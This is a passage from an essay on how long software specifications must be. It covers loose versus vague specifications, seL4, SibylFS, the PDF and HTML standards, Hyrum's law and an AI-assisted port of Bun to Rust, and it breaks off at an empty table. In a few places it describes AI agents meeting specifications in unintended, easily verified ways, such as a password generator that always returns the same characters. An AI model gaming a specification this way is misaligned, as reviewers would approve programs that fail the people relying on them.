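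Wayne's example is a business person who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometers. The request doesn't say whether the tool should be a mobile app or a command, and the person may not like what comes back. Adding that it should be a text box on a website excludes many programs but still doesn't fix the conversion factor. With factors of 1.6, 1.61 and 1.609, a distance of 100 miles becomes 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometers. Someone planning a road trip will accept any of the three. For that person the specification is sufficient, in his term, because every program it reasonably allows would do. Someone who measures race courses would need another sentence in the specification to fix the conversion factor.

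Wayne denies that a specification has to be complete. It has to settle the decisions that the person making the request cares about, but it can leave the others to whoever writes the program, as ordinary requests generally do.

The comic strip's claim still holds for the decisions that people care about. The delivery-fee table consists entirely of such decisions, so even a merely sufficient specification of it is about as long as the code. Wayne also cites automatic program synthesis as a sign that specifications and code are distinct. They are, but the lower limit on specification size also applies to synthesized programs, so the distinction doesn't help a reviewer much.

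Wayne adds the condition that the programmer makes a good-faith attempt, which rules out a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Human programmers and helpful agents mostly respect this condition without instructions, but a proof checker does not enforce it. If the specification constrains only the number on the screen, the checker accepts the mining converter too. Ye and colleagues observed a mild case of the same problem, in which agents met specifications with simpler algorithms than anyone had in mind. A specification that is sufficient for a cooperative programmer may therefore need extra text, such as limits on running time and network access, before a proof that a program meets it gives much assurance.

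Good faith and shared conventions probably explain some optimistic estimates of specification length. Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, estimates in *Communications of the ACM* that a couple of prose sentences can adequately specify 95% of the code that programmers write, because the code is trivial. Two sentences are adequate only if the reader fills in the rest in the usual way. Wayne writes in *Using Formal Methods* that a high-level specification can be orders of magnitude smaller than the code, but he means partial specifications, each covering only what its writer cares about in one component.

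### Where the missing decisions come from

Short prompts can produce whole programs. News Anyway's *OpenAI Codex Vibe Coding Builds a Custom Clipboard App* (2026) retells how Stephen Council, a Business Insider reporter, used 190 words to describe to Codex a tool for keeping several copied texts at once on his MacBook. Five minutes and 26 seconds later, he had an app with nine copy-and-paste slots and a menu-bar icon. Anyone who builds such an app has to decide whether the slots survive a restart, whether they hold images, and whether they keep a password that the user copied by accident, and a 190-word prompt doesn't have room for many such decisions.

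Conditional complexity, with the model as the information given in advance, explains how this is possible. If a language model always picks its most likely output, the model and the prompt determine the program, so the program's complexity given the model is at most the length of the prompt plus a constant. A 190-word prompt is roughly 1,100 bytes. (If the model chooses at random, the bound must also include the random choices.) The lower limit still holds, because without the model a description would also have to contain whatever the model contributed.

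The model contributes decisions that nobody has approved. Suppose a program leaves open 20 decisions that its user cares about, and the model picks the user's preferred option 95% of the time, independently for each. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 such decisions, the chance falls to about 0.6%. This may be why a personal clipboard tool can work on the first try while a system like Symphony needs a long document and several rounds of repair.

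The user with 100 decisions could state only the exceptions, about five on average, which would make the prompt around twenty times shorter than a complete specification. This reduces the work of writing much more than the work of reviewing, because somebody still has to check all 100 decisions to find the five wrong ones. With a clipboard tool, the user can find them by using it, but with payroll software, some of them would show up as wrong payments.

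A prompt is also a specification only together with a particular model. A newer model may fill the gaps differently, so running the same prompt next year may produce a program that behaves differently in the places the prompt leaves open.

### "Immense" specifications

The dispute is much older than AI agents. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would never matter much in practice, partly because specifications of real systems are so long. They wrote that algorithms have short, stable specifications, but those of real systems are "frequently of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves". Specifications of compilers and operating systems, they argued, fill volumes, change daily or even hourly, and are never believed to be complete.

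An extreme case is the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for uphill and downhill. Whether the specification has to be long depends on where the rates came from. If each rate were the product of a factor for grade, a factor for terrain and a factor for shift, with 50 grades, two kinds of terrain and 30 types of shift, then 82 numbers and a multiplication would replace 3,000 rates. If unions and managers negotiated the rates one at a time, the specification would have to list nearly all of them.

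De Millo and colleagues also cite an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code of a production system, and they call this code unverifiable by definition. That goes too far, since one can prove that a program shows a certain message in a certain situation. But the specification must then contain both the message and the situation, so for this code it would be about as long as a clean implementation.

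Other parts of their case now look weak. They predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program, but the verification of seL4 refutes that. They also considered verification worthless unless people read the proofs, though human reading matters less when a small program checks them. Their claim about length has held up better, since the specification of seL4 is 58% as long as its code, which is the same order of magnitude.

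Klein and colleagues found that specification and code grow in proportion across seL4's calls. In *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, Staples and colleagues (2013) also used the user manual to count each call's function points, a measure of how much software does. Code size correlated strongly with specification size, but function points did not correlate significantly with either. This is expected if the specification and code mostly record the same cases. But seL4 is only one system, and a kernel has an unusually large share of case analysis and little of the clever computation that makes sorting code long.

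De Millo and colleagues (1979) raise a further objection that applies to the way OpenAI wrote Symphony. They argue that agreement between a program and its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. If engineers adjust the specification whenever the program turns out differently, the proof mainly confirms that they copied correctly. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, reply in effect that such adjustments are unavoidable. In one of their examples, a machine routes packages to bins through a series of switches. The obvious specification requires every package to reach its bin, but when two packages follow each other too closely, a switch has no time to move between them. The specification therefore has to permit some misrouted packages and state what happens to them. The designers learn this only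 by thinking about the mechanism, and it makes the specification longer.

### Specifications that run

Hayes and Jones (1989) argued in *Specifications Are Not (Necessarily) Executable* against requiring every specification to run. They thought this requirement would push writers toward describing a method instead of a result, and toward choosing one answer where several would do.

A decompression program shows what the demand can cost. Its specification takes one line:

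```
decompress(a) = the file f for which compress(f) = a
```

A version that runs at a useful speed has to describe how to unpack the archive, and the reader has to work out that this reverses the compression. The other problem arises with a hotel program that must assign a free room, no matter which. An executable specification might assign the free room with the lowest number, and a reader can't tell whether the hotel wants that rule or the writer just had to pick one. Readers face the same doubt on almost every line of Symphony's pseudocode.

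Fuchs (1992) responded in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* by rewriting examples from Hayes and Jones in logic-programming languages, which have a built-in search for answers. The rewritten versions ran and were nearly as abstract as the originals. The search program from the previous section is a general form of the same idea, but it would be far too slow to decompress even a 1,000-byte file.

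Slowness matters less for review, however, than it seems. There are only 65,793 files of at most two bytes, so a computer can run the decompression specification on tiny cases almost at once, and it can sort five numbers by trying at most 120 arrangements. A reviewer who sees what a specification allows on small inputs will catch many mistakes, such as the sorting specification that accepts 0, 1, 2. So Hayes and Jones give the better advice on how to write a specification, and Fuchs is right that being able to run one is valuable.

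### Naur's text-formatting problem

Dijkstra, in a passage that Gonzalez quotes, doubted the common assumption that programming in plain English would be easier. He argued that changing the interface between person and machine can increase the work for both, rather than just shifting a fixed amount of work from one to the other. As evidence he pointed to mathematics, which in his account made little progress while people wrote it in words and advanced much faster after Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole introduced symbols. On this view, a complete specification in English could be longer than the code.

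A small problem that Peter Naur published in 1969 is a good test. A text consists of words separated by blanks or line breaks. The program must rearrange it into lines of at most M characters, breaking only between words and fitting as many words as possible on each line. Naur's description is one short paragraph, and it leaves open, for example, what happens to two blanks in a row or to a word longer than M.

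Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a more careful English version in 1975, which was several times as long as Naur's. Bertrand Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, still found several kinds of faults in their text, including "silence", where the text omits some feature of the problem, and "overspecification", where it describes a solution instead of the problem. Symphony's specification has both faults. Meyer then wrote a mathematical specification and used it to produce a better English one.

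With "word" meaning an unbroken run of characters other than blanks and line breaks, a precise specification can look like this:

```
if some word of the text has more than M characters: result = ERROR
otherwise the result is a list of lines such that
  the words of the result are the words of the text, in the same order
  every line has at least one word, with one blank between words
  every line has at most M characters
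  length(line i) + 1 + length(first word of line i+1) > M,  for all i but the last
```

The last condition expresses "as many words as fit": the next line's first word would not have fitted. Together the conditions allow exactly one result for every text. With M = 10, "the cat sat on a mat" must become the three lines "the cat", "sat on a" and "mat". A clean implementation is hardly longer:

```
def fill(text, M):
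    lines = []
    for w in text.split():
        if len(w) > M:
            return ERROR
        if lines and len(lines[-1]) + 1 + len(w) <= M:
            lines[-1] += " " + w
        else:
            lines.append(w)
    return lines
```

That is six lines against ten, and the comparison `+ 1 + ... M` appears in both. The specification is somewhat easier to judge because each condition can be checked separately, while the loop makes sense only as a whole. But most of the length of both texts comes from decisions about blanks, long words and full lines, and a reviewer has to consider each decision in either text. Splitting an overlong word across two lines instead would mean changing a few lines of the program and about as many of the specification.

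## How leaving choices open shortens a specification, and when it lengthens it

The specification of the text-formatting problem allows exactly one result for every text. Without its last condition, which requires lines to be as full as possible, the specification is one line shorter and allows 20 ways of breaking "the cat sat on a mat" into lines of at most 10 characters. It also allows a much simpler program that puts every word on its own line. That may be enough for someone who only needs the text to fit on a narrow screen.

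The lower limit on a specification's length depends on the simplest program the specification allows, so leaving choices open can reduce that limit. But describing exactly which choices are open also takes text, sometimes more than describing one acceptable program.

### Loose and vague

A loose specification allows more than one behavior for the same input but still determines whether any given behavior is acceptable. A vague specification leaves some cases undecided. For example, "Lines should be reasonably full" is vague, while "Every line except the last fills at least half the width" is loose, and two reviewers can't disagree about whether a given text meets it.

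In *SibylFS* (2015), Ridge, Sheets and colleagues warn against confusing a specification that allows several outcomes with one that is vague. SibylFS is a formal specification of file systems that a computer can also use as a test oracle, to decide whether an observed run is acceptable. One of their tests tries to rename an empty directory to the name of a directory that has files in it. The specification allows two error codes, EEXIST and ENOTEMPTY. One file system returned EPERM ("operation not permitted"), and the checker reported a violation. If the specification had only required "a suitable error", nobody could have said whether EPERM was wrong.

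Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, in *Engineering with Logic*, describe a similar specification for the internet protocol TCP. They say it is a common misconception that a rigorous specification must be tight. They also want specifications to cover every possible input, including unexpected ones, because gaps there can become security holes. A specification can do this loosely, with a clause such as "any response to a malformed message is acceptable". If it omits the case, it is vague, because readers can't tell whether the writer meant to allow any response or forgot the case.

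POSIX, the standard for operating-system interfaces, has separate words for some of these cases. As Ridge and colleagues explain, behavior is "undefined" if a program calls a function with invalid arguments, and "unspecified" if the arguments are valid but the standard leaves the result open. "Implementation-defined" behavior is like unspecified behavior, except that the makers of each system should document what their system does.

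### Choices by the programmer and choices at run time

The programmer settles some open choices once. When several errors apply to a rename, the order of the checks in the code determines which one the caller gets, normally the same one every time. Other choices depend on timing or chance and vary from run to run. Bishop and colleagues report that repeating one test on a single TCP implementation can produce many significantly different records of what happened.

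A specification that only lists the acceptable results for each input leaves open whether a program always returns the same one or chooses again on each run. A lottery machine that draws a new number each time meets "Return a number from 1 to 49", but so does a program that always returns 7. Ruling that program out takes a condition on many runs together, because any single 7 is acceptable. Requiring the same result whenever the input is the same also takes a condition that compares runs.

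### One clause in place of pages

Suppose a shop queries its database for all customers in order of city, with `SELECT name, city FROM customers ORDER BY city`. The SQL language leaves open the order of customers who live in the same city. Ten customers in Paris can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and the actual one depends on how the database stored the rows, which index it uses and how it divides the work among processors. A specification that fixed the actual order would have to describe all of this, while one that leaves it open needs only the clause "rows with equal sort keys may appear in any order". In a formal specification even that clause may be unnecessary, because the two lines that specify sorting already leave ties open when the list contains records instead of integers.

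The C standard also leaves some evaluation orders open. In `f() + g()`, the compiler may call either function first, so if f prints "a" and g prints "b", the output can be "ab" or "ba". Specifying the order that existing compilers produce would mean describing their optimizers, which differ from one another and change between versions.

A specification for a memory allocator can leave open where each block goes, because the location rarely matters to the program that requested it. The specification only has to require that each block be large enough and not overlap any block in use. Stating this takes a sentence or two, while the code that finds such blocks quickly can run to thousands of lines.

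How much an open choice shortens a specification depends on how long the description of the omitted mechanism would be. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, give the example of a function that hands out ID numbers. The loose version picks any member of the set of free IDs. A stricter version takes the first ID from a list, so it has to maintain the list as well as the set. This adds only a few lines because a list is a simple mechanism.

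Leaving choices open also saves little when a specification consists mostly of cases. The seL4 kernel's specification, then about 5,500 lines long, left details open in only three main places: the order in which the kernel hands out certain hardware identifiers, the order in which it deletes access rights when a program revokes them, and the choice of which thread to run next. Matichuk and Murray estimate that a version with no open choices would have reused about 98% of the text.

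The free choices were still useful because they made the proofs more durable. The seL4 team had proved that the kernel protects data from unauthorized changes whichever runnable thread it picks next, so that proof still holds if the team changes the scheduler, the part of the kernel that picks the thread.

### Listing a directory while it changes

A program lists a directory by opening it and then asking for one name at a time. If nobody changes the directory in the meantime, a single sentence specifies the result: the program gets every name exactly once, in any order.

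But other programs may create and delete files during the listing. Ridge and colleagues give the rules that POSIX intends and that real file systems follow as far as they could observe. If nobody touches a file during the listing, its name must appear exactly once. If somebody creates a file during the listing, or deletes one before its name is listed, the name may or may not appear. A name already listed does not appear again when somebody deletes the file.

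The specification has to track every change to the directory since the program opened it. Comparing the directory's contents at the start with its contents now is not enough, because somebody may have deleted a file and then created it again. The name is in the directory both times, so a specification based on that comparison would require the listing to include the file, but POSIX allows the listing to leave it out.

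For each open listing, SibylFS keeps one set of names that must still appear and another of names that may. In a directory that starts with files a, b and c, the sets could develop like this:

| Event | Must still appear | May appear |
|---|---|---|
| A program opens the directory | a, b, c | none |
| The listing returns a | b, c | none |
| Somebody deletes b | c | b |
| Somebody creates d | c | b, d |
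| Somebody creates b again | c | b, d |

If nothing else changes, the rest of the listing can take eleven forms: c alone, or c together with b, d or both, in any order. A listing is wrong if it leaves out c, repeats a name or includes a made-up one.

A program can meet all these rules in one line by copying the list of names when it opens the directory and returning the copy. Ridge and colleagues point out that a good specification is conceptually more complex here than any particular implementation. The specification has to allow every acceptable sequence of names and exclude the others, while an implementation only has to produce one of them. This is consistent with the lower limit, which doesn't restrict how long a specification can be.

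Requiring the copy would make the specification short again, but then any file system that reads names from disk as it goes would violate it, and copying a directory with a million files takes time and memory. Allowing any list of names would also make it short, but then the author of a backup program could not rely on seeing every file. Most of the text is there to guarantee something useful to backup programs without prescribing how file systems work.

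For a reviewer judging a single file system that makes the copy, "the names at the moment of opening" is the better specification because it is shorter and guarantees more.

### Any error that applies

A description of a set of acceptable results can also be short if the notation suits it. Renaming a file can fail for many reasons, and several can apply at once. For example, renaming a file to the name of a non-empty directory may produce EISDIR, EEXIST or ENOTEMPTY. A program runs its checks one after another and returns the first error it finds, but the specification has to allow every error that could come first under some order of checks.

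Ridge and colleagues sort the checks for renaming into five groups: the combination of source and destination, attempts to rename the root directory, attempts to move a directory into itself, the parent directories, and permissions. Counting only which groups fail, there are 31 combinations with at least one failure. Instead of listing them, the specification joins the five groups with what they call a parallel combinator, written `|||`. It collects the errors from all groups, and a file system may return any one of them. The whole rule, including the case where source and destination are the same and nothing happens, fits in about eight short lines.

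The operator lets the writer leave the order open, but the specification must still include the checks. Likewise, if `|||` joined the rows of the delivery-fee table, a chilled order to an island could cost either 12.50 or 14.00, but the table would still have thirteen rows.

### The cost of checking

If a specification allows exactly one result, testing a program against it is easy, because the checker can run both on the same input and compare the results. With a loose specification, the checker has to decide whether the observed run is one of many acceptable runs, and some of the program's choices aren't visible right away. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a sequence number or window size that a TCP implementation picks internally and that affects its messages only many steps later. Until then, the checker has to track every possibility, and twenty hidden yes-or-no choices already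 produce about a million combinations.

Checking about 1,000 TCP traces (records of observed runs) took 2,500 CPU-hours, or two and a half hours per trace. Tom Ridge and Peter Sewell, who had worked on the TCP project, later helped write SibylFS with this slowness in mind. SibylFS checks 20,000 file-system traces in about a minute on a four-core machine, or roughly 12 milliseconds of processor time per trace. Ridge and colleagues caution that the two tasks are not directly comparable, although the specifications and traces are similar in size and character. Bishop and colleagues add that preliminary experiments in 2017 suggested speed was much less of a concern for the TCP checker too.

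SibylFS gains most of its speed by resolving choices quickly. When a program reads from a file, for instance, the system may return fewer bytes than the program asked for. The checker lists every possible number of bytes, and the system's reply immediately rules out all but one. But file systems may update file timestamps only periodically, which leaves so many possibilities open that checking takes too long, so Ridge and colleagues left this part largely untested.

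Bishop and colleagues recommend designing new protocols so that implementations report their internal choices as they make them, and the checker never has to infer those choices. A proof also avoids this problem, because it covers all runs at once, but reviewers who want to see which recorded runs a loose specification allows still have to do the computation that checking requires.

### Open choices that turn out badly

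A program can provably meet a loose specification and still make foolish choices. Suppose the shop's website shows customers 20 at a time and sends the database a separate query for each page. Because the order of ties is open, the database may order the Paris customers differently for each query. One of them can then appear on two pages and another on none, although every query returned a correct result. On a small test table the order would probably stay the same, so a programmer or an AI agent could easily miss the problem.

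Two correct programs can also resolve an open choice in incompatible ways. TCP sends data in numbered pieces, and if two pieces overlap, the TCP specification by Bishop and colleagues lets the receiver reassemble them in any reasonable way. An attacker could send two versions of the same stretch of data, the first harmless and the second containing a harmful command. If a firewall keeps the first version and the computer behind it keeps the second, the firewall detects nothing harmful and forwards both. Bishop and colleagues consider this freedom arguably poor protocol design.

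AI implementers make such cases more likely when their main deliverable is a proof, because they can settle any open choice according to the preference for easily verified programs that Ye and colleagues observed. If a password generator must return "16 letters or digits", the easiest program to verify always returns the same 16 characters. A reviewer of a loose specification therefore has to consider the worst option it allows for each open choice. This takes less reading than a full description of the mechanism, but not necessarily less thought.

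### The refinement paradox

Suppose a cash machine prints a four-digit number on each receipt, and the specification allows any four-digit number. A program that prints the customer's PIN meets the specification, because every number it prints is allowed, and a proof of refinement would succeed.

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) describes what researchers call the refinement paradox in its simplest form. One variable, v, is visible to an observer, and another, h, is hidden. The specification "choose v from T", where T is the set of possible values, can be correctly refined to "set v to h", which reveals h to the observer.

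The paradox arises because refinement is checked one run at a time, while secrecy depends on comparing runs. The specification allows all 100 million combinations of receipt number and PIN, so someone who finds a receipt learns nothing about the PIN. The program produces only the 10,000 combinations in which the two are equal. The specification allows each of these, but the receipt now reveals the PIN.

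The seL4 team ran into this problem with the scheduler. Their specification let the kernel run any ready thread, or none. Matichuk and Murray explain that this allowed a malicious scheduler to choose the next thread based on secret data, so that other programs could infer the secret from the order in which threads ran. Nobody could prove from that specification that the kernel keeps secrets, because some kernels that meet it leak them.

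Morgan solves this with a stricter definition of refinement, under which an implementation may reveal no more than its specification does. He adds a third variable, the "shadow", which holds all the values that the hidden variable could have, given what the observer has seen. At the cash machine, the shadow starts with 10,000 PINs. It still holds all of them after the machine prints an arbitrary number, but only one after the machine prints the PIN. The new definition therefore does not accept the program that prints the PIN as a refinement of the one that prints an arbitrary number. A program that revealed only whether the PIN is odd or even would leave 5,000 possibilities, and erasing that information later would not restore the other 5,000, because the observer may remember it.

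A definition that forbade all refinements would also keep secrets, so Morgan had to show that his was not too strict. He used it to derive the known Dining Cryptographers protocol, which lets a group learn whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing which one. His definition also leaves ordinary refinement unchanged for parts of a program that don't involve hidden data. Using the definition adds little to the length of a specification, since the writer mainly has to mark which data are hidden. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still calls the refinement of information-flow security an "old difficult task" and adopts Morgan's solution in a framework for the proof assistant Isabelle.

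Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, keep the usual definition of refinement and strengthen the secrecy property instead. They divide the system into domains, with a policy that states which domains may pass information to which. They prove that if a specification has their property, so does every refinement of it. This requires that the specification leave open nothing that a domain can observe. If the same action in the same state can have two outcomes, every domain must see the same thing in both.

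Removing free choices adds back some of the length they saved. *Verified information flow security*, a progress log by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, noted in June 2012 that the secrecy proof needed a largely deterministic specification. To avoid writing a second specification that was 98% the same, Matichuk and Murray replaced free choices with slots. Each slot takes a function that narrows the options, for example to the first ID on a list, and falls back to the full set if the function returns anything unacceptable. Proofs about the specification with open slots hold however the slots are filled. The change affected about 2% of the specification and about 1,000 of 65,000 lines of proof, although the new scheduler was still in development.

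It took so little because leaving choices open had done little to shorten seL4's specification. A specification that covers a large mechanism with one clause would have to describe whatever part of the mechanism an outsider can observe. For the database, that could include how it orders ties, if the order could reveal something confidential, such as which customers recently changed their records.

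A specification also leaves open anything it does not mention. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that its finished proof, published in 2013, does not cover some covert channels, which pass information through side effects such as timing. If the cash machine's specification does not mention time, a program could print random receipt numbers and still reveal the PIN by how long it takes to print them.

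## Compatibility with existing behavior as a source of unavoidable detail

When users rely on something a program happens to do, that behavior can become a requirement even if the specification left it open. Suppose the online shop's software exports each day's orders as a text file with commas between the fields, and a small mistake adds an extra comma to the end of every line. An accountant writes a script that expects the resulting empty last field. When a programmer later removes the comma, the script stops working. The shop puts the comma back, and from then on any replacement for the program has to write it too. A complete specification of the export now needs a line about the comma, although nobody decided that orders should end with one.

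### Hyrum's law

Software engineers call this effect Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. In *What Is Software Engineering?*, a chapter of the 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google*, Winters applies it to any API, the set of functions through which other programs use a system. Once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever its written promises.

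In the SE Radio interview *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright traces the observation to years of maintenance work on Google's code. While reorganizing some basic file functions, his team changed a comment, which moved the lines below it, and tests elsewhere in the company began to fail. Somebody had pasted an error message into a test as the expected result, and the message included the number of the line that produced it.

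The law can't be literally true. *Validity*, a chapter of an online Java book, points out that a program has more observable properties than there are people on Earth, and that probably nobody relies on how many degrees it heats the processor. Only the properties that somebody relies on are requirements, so the shortest adequate specification can be far shorter than a full description of the program. But nobody has a list of those properties, so an engineer who replaces the program has to copy more than its users need.

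### Two de facto standards

Bishop and colleagues distinguish two standards that can arise without anyone writing them down. One is the envelope of everything existing implementations do, and the other is the sum of everything existing client programs assume. A new client has to work with any behavior in the envelope, because it may meet any of the implementations. A new implementation has to satisfy the existing clients' assumptions, or those clients will fail.

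For example, if some shops export dates as 2026-10-07 and others as 07/10/2026, a new accounting script has to read both forms. A new export program only has to write a form that every existing script accepts. If some scripts accept only the first form and others only the second, no single format will work for all of them.

Each client works with some set of implementations, and a new implementation has to be in all of these sets. Adding a client can only remove candidates. The lower limit on the specification depends on the simplest remaining program, so the limit can rise as clients accumulate but can't fall. If there has only ever been one implementation, the limit can't rise above that program's complexity. All the clients work with that program, so requiring the same behavior is always sufficient.

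A specification doesn't necessarily need a separate line for each quirk. Winters gives the example of a hash table, which stores elements at positions computed from their contents. Five words put into one came out in the order durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana, one of 120 possible orders. A loose specification covers this with "in any order". If clients come to rely on the order in thousands of different tables, the shortest way to state the requirement is to specify how the table computes positions, rather than list every order. The mechanism that the loose specification left out then becomes part of the required behavior.

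### PDF

The PDF format looks like an easy case because it has an international standard, an industry body that maintains it, a huge number of example files and about 60 viewers. In *Room for Disagreement*, Galois, a company that does formal-methods research under contract, describes its attempt to turn part of the standard into a precise definition.

The standard is 1,000 pages of English. It lets a small image inside a page state its properties under full names or abbreviations, so the width can be called `Width` or `W`. Since its first version in 1993, it had not defined what a viewer should do if a file contains both with different values. A test file with eight such images would show eight identical pictures in any viewer that always preferred the abbreviation. Six prominent viewers displayed it in very different ways, and some didn't apply the same rule throughout the file.

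The researchers found the gap while trying to shorten their definition by treating the full name and the abbreviation as two spellings of the same key. The PDF Association could have adopted that and banned files with both, or it could have let the first or last value take precedence. It gave precedence to the abbreviation, which ruled out the simplification. According to Galois, the revision that causes the least trouble is usually one that matches how many existing viewers already behave and is still simple enough to state and to add to the other revisions.

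Gaps like this are a small part of the problem. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, explains that people who can't open a PDF tend to blame the viewer rather than the program that created the file, so every viewer repairs malformed files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but Dodds reports that for most files nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

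Robinson (2020), in *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers*, warns that a single parser (the part of a program that reads a file's structure) may reject a compliant PDF file or accept a faulty one without reporting an error. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022) explains that when PDF experts assembled 100,001 "good" files for a test, they included files that could be corrected unambiguously, so even their idea of a good file depended on repair. The PDF Association also reports that 20% of existing files use features newer than the PDF version they declare.

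The test belonged to SafeDocs, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. According to the PDF Association, the program's approach was to treat all valid inputs as a formal language and build parsers that recognize exactly that language. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF and developed a new language, DaeDaLus, to write it. Dodds is proud of the work but concludes that the result neither described what real viewers do nor set out an agreed standard for what they should do. He sees no clear way to produce a specification that people would accept.

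The two de facto standards, what viewers do and what users assume, help explain the failure. Viewers vary too widely in their behavior to establish how a damaged file should look. Users' assumptions may contradict each other. For example, one person's damaged invoice may look right only in viewer A and another's only in viewer B. If both files are damaged in the same way, no single repair rule satisfies both people.

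The project still produced useful definitions. The abstract of *Daedalus* reports that Galois and the PDF Association built a reference implementation, and that it was the only parser found free of defects in a red-team exercise. This fits Dodds's account, since a parser can be safe without displaying damaged files the way their owners expect. SafeDocs also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable definition of much of the format. According to the PDF Association's *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF*, the model led to several changes that brought the standard closer to de facto practice. People can still agree on PDF, but they do so one detail at a time, and each agreement adds text.

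### How small is the niche?

Dodds draws a general conclusion from PDF. The success stories of formal verification are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, whose specifications are mathematically clean, stable and widely accepted. He considers these systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche. For a web browser or a word processor, he thinks there is reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification can be written. *Proofs in the Wild*, the slides for an earlier talk (Dodds, 2024), ranks systems from easiest to hardest to specify: cryptographic algorithms, operating systems, document formats, reactor controls, browsers and conversational AI. He knew of industrial examples only for the first two levels.

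His own list of successes makes the claim less clear-cut, because it includes parsers, and reading a PDF is a parsing problem. The difficulty of specifying a program seems to depend more on its history than on what kind of program it is. A parser is easy to specify if the designers of a new format define the format completely before anyone uses it, and hard if thirty years of files and viewers already exist.

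Past verification successes are also weak evidence of how much software is easy to specify. Verification was expensive, so people chose systems that were easy to specify, and they would have done so whether such systems made up 1% of software or 30%.

The claim that no precise specification can be written is too strong if taken literally. Any PDF viewer precisely specifies one way to read every file, but people have not agreed on which viewer's reading to accept. Bishop and colleagues and the SibylFS project wrote precise specifications of TCP and file systems long after they were built, using looseness to allow for differences between implementations.

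Dodds's experience with clients is stronger evidence. When he tells them that their system contradicts their documents, they often reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago. When he asks whether the specification should allow a certain behavior, they haven't thought about the situation. A complete specification would have to answer every such question, and nobody has done so, although the program does something in each case. For most software, answering them all may take more effort than it is worth, which is a weaker claim than saying that complete specifications can't exist.

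### HTML

HTML, the language of web pages, had the same problem as PDF and dealt with it differently. Web pages are full of mistakes, and browsers used to repair them in different ways. For example, an author may open a bold section, open an italic section inside it, and then close them in the wrong order:

```
<b>one<i>two</b>three</i>
```

The HTML standard now requires every browser to display this text with "one" in bold, "two" in bold and italic, and "three" only in italic. Its parsing algorithm covers every possible input, however badly formed. One part splits the text into tags and ordinary characters and has about 80 states. The other part builds the structure of the page and has more than twenty modes, each with its own rules for tags. The major browsers replaced their own parsing code with implementations of this algorithm between about 2010 and 2012, and since then the same malformed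 page should have the same structure in all of them.

HTML is therefore evidence that a precise specification is possible even after decades of inconsistent repair, though it only partly answers Dodds, since parsing is a small part of a browser. But the parsing specification is not short. A programmer can translate its algorithm into code almost state by state, so it is about as long as a clean implementation.

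Getting programs to adopt a common behavior was probably easier for HTML than it would be for PDF. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, browsers update themselves, and the companies work on the standard together. The makers of about 60 PDF viewers would have to coordinate their changes, and people expect a contract from 1998 to look the way it did when they signed it.

### The old program as its own specification

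Most old programs have no standard, so anyone replacing one has only the program to work from. A large recent example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that AI agents translated it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Bun was ported because many of its bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler rejects. The figures come from an interested party, because Sumner created Bun, Anthropic owns it, and the agents used an Anthropic model.

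Nobody wrote a specification of Bun for its port from Zig to Rust. The existing test suite and the old code defined correct behavior. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work with a Bun written in any language. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. The new code was to follow the old code as closely as a mechanical translation would. Sumner started with three files, and for each one, two reviewing agents checked that the Rust version behaved like the Zig original.

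The port passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner says that his team skipped or deleted no tests. It still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed, so the suite's well over a million checks were only a partial specification. In one regression, the new program crashed on text in an encoding that uses two bytes per unit when the text had an odd number of bytes. The old program had ignored the last byte, and the team restored that behavior. In another, a leftover placeholder lowered the number of long file names Bun can store from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test covered the limit, but real projects reached it.

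The tests also required behavior that nobody wanted for its own sake. One required Bun to report an error rather than crash when given a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version needs less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

In principle, the specification can be one line, "The new program does whatever the old one does," and anyone satisfied with the old program can approve it without reading half a million lines of code. In terms of conditional complexity, the old program is information the reader already has. No proof of equivalence exists for Bun, and the team would not have wanted exact equivalence. The new version fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the old one. The old Zig code could also write past the end of a list on macOS and Linux, where the new Rust code stops with an error.

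The right specification would therefore be "like the old program, except", followed by a list of exceptions. Some exceptions cover many bugs, such as "it never corrupts memory". Others cover a single bug, such as help text in the wrong color, and need a line each. Someone has to find these individual bugs and decide whether to fix them, and any mistake that nobody notices remains required behavior.

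Sumner also reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any public release in his own copy, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the Rust version. The lack of visible trouble in one large client is good evidence about the behavior that client relies on, but weaker evidence about the behavior Bun's other users rely on.

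### Dropping accreted detail

Details like the extra comma are arguably accidents that a specification should leave out, letting the dependent programs adapt. This sometimes works. The documentation of Java's hash table, however, warns that the order of its elements may change, but in practice the order stays the same for years, so programmers depend on it without noticing. For example, some tests may pass only because the test that prepares their data always runs first. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) describes how upgrading Java can break thousands of places at a large company that keeps all its code in one repository.

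| Response | Specification afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
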